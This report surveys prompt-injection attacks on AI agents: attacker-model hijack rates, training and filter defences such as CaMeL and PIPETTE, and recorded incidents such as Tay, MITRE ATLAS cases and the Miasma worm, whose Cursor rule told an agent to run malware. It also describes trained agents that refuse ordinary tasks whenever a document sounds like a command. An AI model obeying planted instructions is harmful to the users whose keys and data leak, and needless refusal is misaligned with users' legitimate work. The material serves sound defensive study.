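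Gemini 4 Argon seemed fully resistant to prompt injection until an equally capable model attacked it. As an attacker, Argon was good at making the planted request look like a necessary part of the user's task. Tests that use a year-old attacker model can therefore give a misleading picture of the current risk.

The figures probably overstate the danger to users of Google's products, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model. In a separate test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a version of the attack run by GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts each. An outside attacker also may not see how someone else's agent reacts to each attempt, but they could practise on their own account and then send only the version that worked.

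Other tests give very different rates. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average across many models. Newer models did not always do better. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but 8.4% for the small GPT-5 Nano. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

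Rankings of different companies' models are hard to trust. Gray Swan's automated test, Shade, replays 85 recorded agent sessions up to the point where the planted text arrives, then lets the model under test continue. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may behave oddly when continuing another model's session. It also notes that Shade's attacker trained against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against some models than others.

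### Training models to rank instructions

One way to defend a model is to teach it whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to put the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above any text from tools. Later methods train on examples of attacks. StruQ teaches the model to respond to a document with planted instructions exactly as it would to the clean document. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that serves the attacker.

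Reinforcement learning lets the agent act and then scores the result. A simple score is

reward = U × (1 − I)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and I is 1 if it carries out the injected one. In the museum example, an agent that adds only the visit scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. One that adds both entries scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and one that gives up scores 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. The last two failures need opposite corrections, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

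Such training needs a large supply of attacks, and developers now train other models to produce them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one such attacker, which improved by training against the models it was helping to defend. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training on adaptive attacks made Gemini much harder to hijack without significantly affecting its normal performance, but that no model is completely immune.

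In November 2026, *PIPETTE* showed that more attacks do not always make better training data. It ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.39% and collected 4,282. *PIPETTE* repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B, where the difference was much smaller. It then trained each model on each collection in two ways: supervised training, which copies recorded good behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which uses the score above. Finally, it tried three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three hijacked.

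| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, correctly reports that the larger collection did worse in three of four tests. However, two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, and only the first row shows a large gap. Zorz also explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the result doesn't mean that training on attacks is worse than not training.

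The likely cause is repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, it earns its reward by using the same trick on every task. Both programs had a safeguard to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He, Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model describe the method behind each attack, and rewarded their own attack program for methods it had not used before:

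coverage reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds, and E, between 0 and 1, measures how well the methods already found explain it. A reworded copy of an earlier attack has an E near 1, so it earns almost nothing. The researchers tested the idea by measuring how well each program's collected methods explained a separate family of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while the new program's reached about 0.60.

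Adaptive attacks succeeded against agents trained on the more varied attacks in at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested. Each attack had about 250 attempts per task. The researchers had also changed how they trained the agent, so the variety may not fully explain the result.

Training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. The original Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. After training on the PISmith or RL-Hammer attacks, it completed between 49.5% and 60.8%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. The agents probably learned to stop whenever a document contained anything that sounded like a command. The new method avoided this, and Qwen3-4B trained with it completed 64.9%. Both models are small, which may explain why training harmed them more than Google found it harmed Gemini.

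### Filters

A filter checks text before it reaches the model, or checks the model's output before other software acts on it. Developers can add one without retraining the model, and it stops many careless or copied attacks.

Filters that look for suspicious words are easy to evade, because the same request can be put in other words, another language or another format. Filters that are language models classify text by meaning more accurately, but an attacker can search for wording that gets past both the filter and the model, as with detectors for adversarial images. A filter also protects only the inputs it checks, so one that checks web pages won't catch instructions hidden in a tool description or a saved memory.

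Filters also cause false alarms. Manuals, recipes and emails from colleagues are full of legitimate instructions, and whether a sentence is an attack may depend on what the user wanted. When PromptGuard detects an attack in an email, it discards the whole email, so the agent also loses the information it needed from it.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The remaining approach assumes that some injections will succeed and restricts what they can do. The simplest version gives the agent only the tools and permissions that the current task requires. An assistant that can read email but not send it cannot forward a confidential message, even if an injection succeeds. It could still leak the message through any other outgoing channel, such as an image link.

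Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted documents and extracts the values the program needs, but cannot call tools. A separate piece of ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each tool call against a security policy.

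For the museum visit, the first model would write a program with three steps: download the page, extract the opening time and add one calendar entry. The planted sentence reaches only the second model, which cannot add a step. At worst, that model could return the wrong opening time. CaMeL does not protect against false information, but it limits the damage to the steps the user's request called for.

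On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That gap is an average, and the design is least suitable when the right steps depend on what a document contains. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the first model cannot plan them without reading the email, which would remove the protection. Someone also has to write the security policies, and the extra model calls take time and money.

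FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. Conseca has a language model write a policy for each task, which saves work but brings back some of the uncertainty of statistical judgement.

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the software can ask the user. This works well for rare and important actions, such as a payment, if the request for approval shows exactly what will happen. An agent that asks about every file and web page takes up much of the time it was supposed to save, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

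## Which attacks have been recorded outside laboratories, 2016 to 2026

Researchers have shown that attackers could interfere with every part of a neural network, but criminals, vandals and spies may target only a few parts. A famous early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day Tay was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

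PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, attributes the attack to users of the message board 4chan, who tweeted offensive language at the chatbot Tay until it produced similar language. They did not need Tay's weights or any special access.

Calling the Tay incident "poisoning" implies that the abuse changed what the model had learned, which is uncertain. Tay also repeated sentences on request, which changes no weights, and journalists traced some of the worst posts to this function. Microsoft described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain how Tay learned from its conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the abuse it had learned.

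Tay shows that a public system that reuses strangers' words can go wrong within hours if nobody checks those words first. It is much weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because their developers usually select and filter users' feedback before training a later model on it.

### What companies say about attacks

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Poisoning worried interviewees more than any other attack, and the researchers thought Tay's fame might be one reason. The interviews measured preparation and worry, neither of which shows whether attacks were happening.

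*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed people who work with AI in industry and compared their systems with the ones researchers imagine. It found that researchers often assume an attacker has information that a real attacker would seldom have. However, surveys and interviews also miss any attacks that companies haven't noticed.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

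*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry, drew part of its evidence from phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another company to collect passwords. Some detectors compare a page's appearance with the logos and designs of well-known brands. The pages that caused trouble for one commercial detector used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or partly covering a logo. Anyone can do this with an image editor, and the result only has to look right to a hurried reader.

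According to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why such attacks would be especially difficult against programs that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders don't have the model's weights, and the owner has no reason to let them send test queries. The model's input measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one independently, as they could with pixels in an image. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

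This argument is about the attackers' methods and does not show that the models are robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search by trial and error. A company that finds an altered file can also rarely tell how the attacker chose the changes. Gradient attacks could therefore be somewhat more common than the record suggests, although an attacker who can succeed with a blurred logo has little reason to use them.

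The finding matters most for how researchers test defences. They usually measure accuracy on altered test inputs, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned what that measure means for systems in use. A phishing detector could score well against tiny pixel changes and still miss a phishing page with half the logo covered.

### What MITRE counts as a case

The catalogue that lists Tay is ATLAS, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began with Microsoft and other companies in 2020. It describes attackers' aims ("tactics") and methods ("techniques") and illustrates them with case studies. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) bases new case studies on real attacks or on realistic red-team exercises, in which security staff play the attacker, so a case in ATLAS need not have had a victim.

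MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reported 33 case studies in September 2025. The training company EC-Council later counted 57, all of which it describes as "real-world", and 170 techniques. Much of the growth came from a project with outside companies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit it with more than 20 new case studies and wider coverage of language models and agents.

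The number of techniques in ATLAS is also easy to misread, because it includes reading a company's technical blog and collecting models that anyone may download. MITRE now rates every technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means that a real attacker has used it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates collecting public models and data as "realized", but reading technical blogs as only "feasible".

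Fourteen of the 16 tactics, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another, have a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one.

The early *Case Studies Page* from the project that became ATLAS lists 11 cases described as "real world attacks on production ML systems", but its selection criteria include researchers and red teams among the attackers.

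| Part attacked | Cases | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Microsoft's Azure service, Microsoft's Edge AI, a face identification system, Cylance's malware detector, a hijacked camera feed | Researchers or red teams in four cases, criminals in the camera case |
| Output first, then input | Proofpoint's email filter, three translation services | Researchers |
| Training data | Tay, VirusTotal | Twitter users; an unknown person |
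| Model file | None | None |
| Software around the model | Clearview AI's code repository | A researcher |
| None (rebuilt from published information) | GPT-2 | Researchers |

Only three of the 11 cases had attackers from outside research and security testing. In the camera case, two people in China fed fabricated videos of faces into a tax system's identity check and used the access to issue fraudulent invoices. In the second case, someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that security companies use for training data. The third case was Tay. None of the three attacks required gradients.

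Seven of the 11 cases involved the input, but researchers or red teams carried out six of those seven, so the count is weak evidence that attackers target the input most. The sample is also small and predates modern chatbots, so its proportions may not hold for the 57 cases. Attackers have since uploaded malicious model files to Hugging Face, and Anthropic has accused companies of using Claude's answers to copy it on a large scale. By contrast, researchers discovered EchoLeak, and it has no reported victims.

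*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, and raised a similar objection. In some cases, academics had attacked working products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

Another public collection, the AI Incident Database, records harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. It covers fraud that uses a cloned voice even if nobody attacked the voice model, so its total is a poor measure of attacks on networks. MITRE also runs an incident-sharing scheme, which CTID says began in September 2024. Anyone can submit a report, but the anonymised data goes to a community of trusted contributors approved by MITRE, so the public record may contain less than those contributors know.

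### The Miasma worm

In June 2026 Miasma, a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself), stole developers' passwords and access keys by exploiting the programs they use for AI-assisted coding. Miasma was a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that the criminal group TeamPCP had released publicly in mid-May, according to The Hacker News (2026).

One branch of Miasma spread through packages, the ready-made software that programmers install from public registries, and published 57 malicious ones on June 3. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes another branch, which wrote directly to code repositories on GitHub. The worm used a stolen access key to add a malicious program to a repository, along with several small files that would start it. Developers could download the repository safely, but opening it in one of several common tools ran the program. The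 program then collected keys for cloud services and GitHub, published them in new public repositories, and used the GitHub keys to infect every repository those keys gave access to. In one case it altered five repositories in 49 seconds.

The worm had five ways to start, and only one required a language model to do anything.

| Tool | What started the malicious program | Did a language model have to follow an instruction? |
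|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A setting that runs a command when a session begins | No |
| Gemini CLI | The same kind of setting | No |
| VS Code, a code editor | A task that runs when someone opens the folder | No |
| The project's test command | An altered command | No |
| Cursor | A written rule telling the agent to run the program as part of project setup | Yes |

Miasma attacked the interface, using prompt injection as one of several triggers. It did not alter any weights, training data or hidden states. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the software around the model ran the command, so even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would have made no difference. Only the Cursor rule reached a neural network, as ordinary text in the input. The 404 Media headline *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* correctly names the people at risk, but a reader could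 easily take it to mean that the models had failed.

SafeDep found 123 repositories with the settings for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It calls this a minimum, because GitHub's search covers only part of each repository. Nobody has published a figure for how many developers opened an infected copy and lost their keys.

### How many Microsoft repositories were infected?

On June 5 GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. Many reports, including Constantin (2026), *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, treat all 73 as hit by the Miasma worm. However, GitHub can also disable uninfected repositories as a precaution. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, one of the first accounts, lists all 73 and says their connection with Miasma would remain circumstantial until someone could inspect their contents.

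Better evidence soon followed for two of the Microsoft repositories. The security company StepSecurity, quoted by The Hacker News, found a malicious change to one called durabletask. The change was made through a contributor's account that attackers had already used in May to infect the durabletask package. It carried a false date in 2020 and sat in an unused part of the repository, which would have made it easy to overlook. SafeDep's list of 123 repositories includes durabletask and one other from Microsoft, a collection of examples for fine-tuning language models. The evidence therefore confirms at least two infections, but there could have been 73 or more.

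The shutdown also broke other companies' automated systems, which fetch a tool from one of the disabled repositories whenever they publish software to Microsoft's cloud.

Tenable traces the start of the campaign to a developer's stolen password or key that had been circulating among criminals for seven weeks, but SafeDep could not confirm how the attackers first got into the repositories it studied. Tenable also reports that the malicious packages carried valid certificates recording how they were built. Such a certificate, like the signature on a model file, can be genuine even when the contents are harmful.

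### Why the record is uneven

The Miasma worm was easy to find because it published its stolen data in public repositories, many of them with the same description. A good backdoor in a model leaves no such evidence, and the owner may see only one strange answer when someone uses the trigger. An attacker can also read a key-value cache without changing anything. Almost no attacks of these two kinds have been recorded, but because they are harder to detect, this is weaker evidence of safety than an absence of recorded worms would be.

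Companies also have reasons to say little about attacks. According to OpenSourceMalware, when customers asked why their systems had stopped working on June 5, a Microsoft employee first suggested a policy violation such as malware, then blamed an "internal management issue". Microsoft later confirmed that it was investigating potentially malicious content. *Інструменти Microsoft з відкритим кодом були зламані* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Microsoft told TechCrunch it had notified a small number of customers but did not immediately say how many.

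Much of what the public knows comes from companies that sell protection, including SafeDep, StepSecurity and Tenable. Two other security vendors, CrowdStrike and Fortinet, helped to expand ATLAS. These companies have an interest in making threats look large and new, but they also have the data and staff to investigate them. SafeDep published file fingerprints and repository names that other people could check, so its count of infected repositories deserves more trust than its broader claim that attackers noticed the weakness of coding tools before most defenders did.

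Counts of real-world attacks also rise when they include demonstrations. A 2026 memorandum on data poisoning from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) lists Tay among "Prominent Real-World Data Poisoning Case Studies". The next entry, on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, is the 2023 demonstration by Carlini and colleagues, which harmed no public dataset. The list also includes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites whose claims some chatbots have repeated. That campaign is real, but a chatbot can pick up a false claim from a live web search as well as from its training data, and the repeated claim alone does not show which source it came from.
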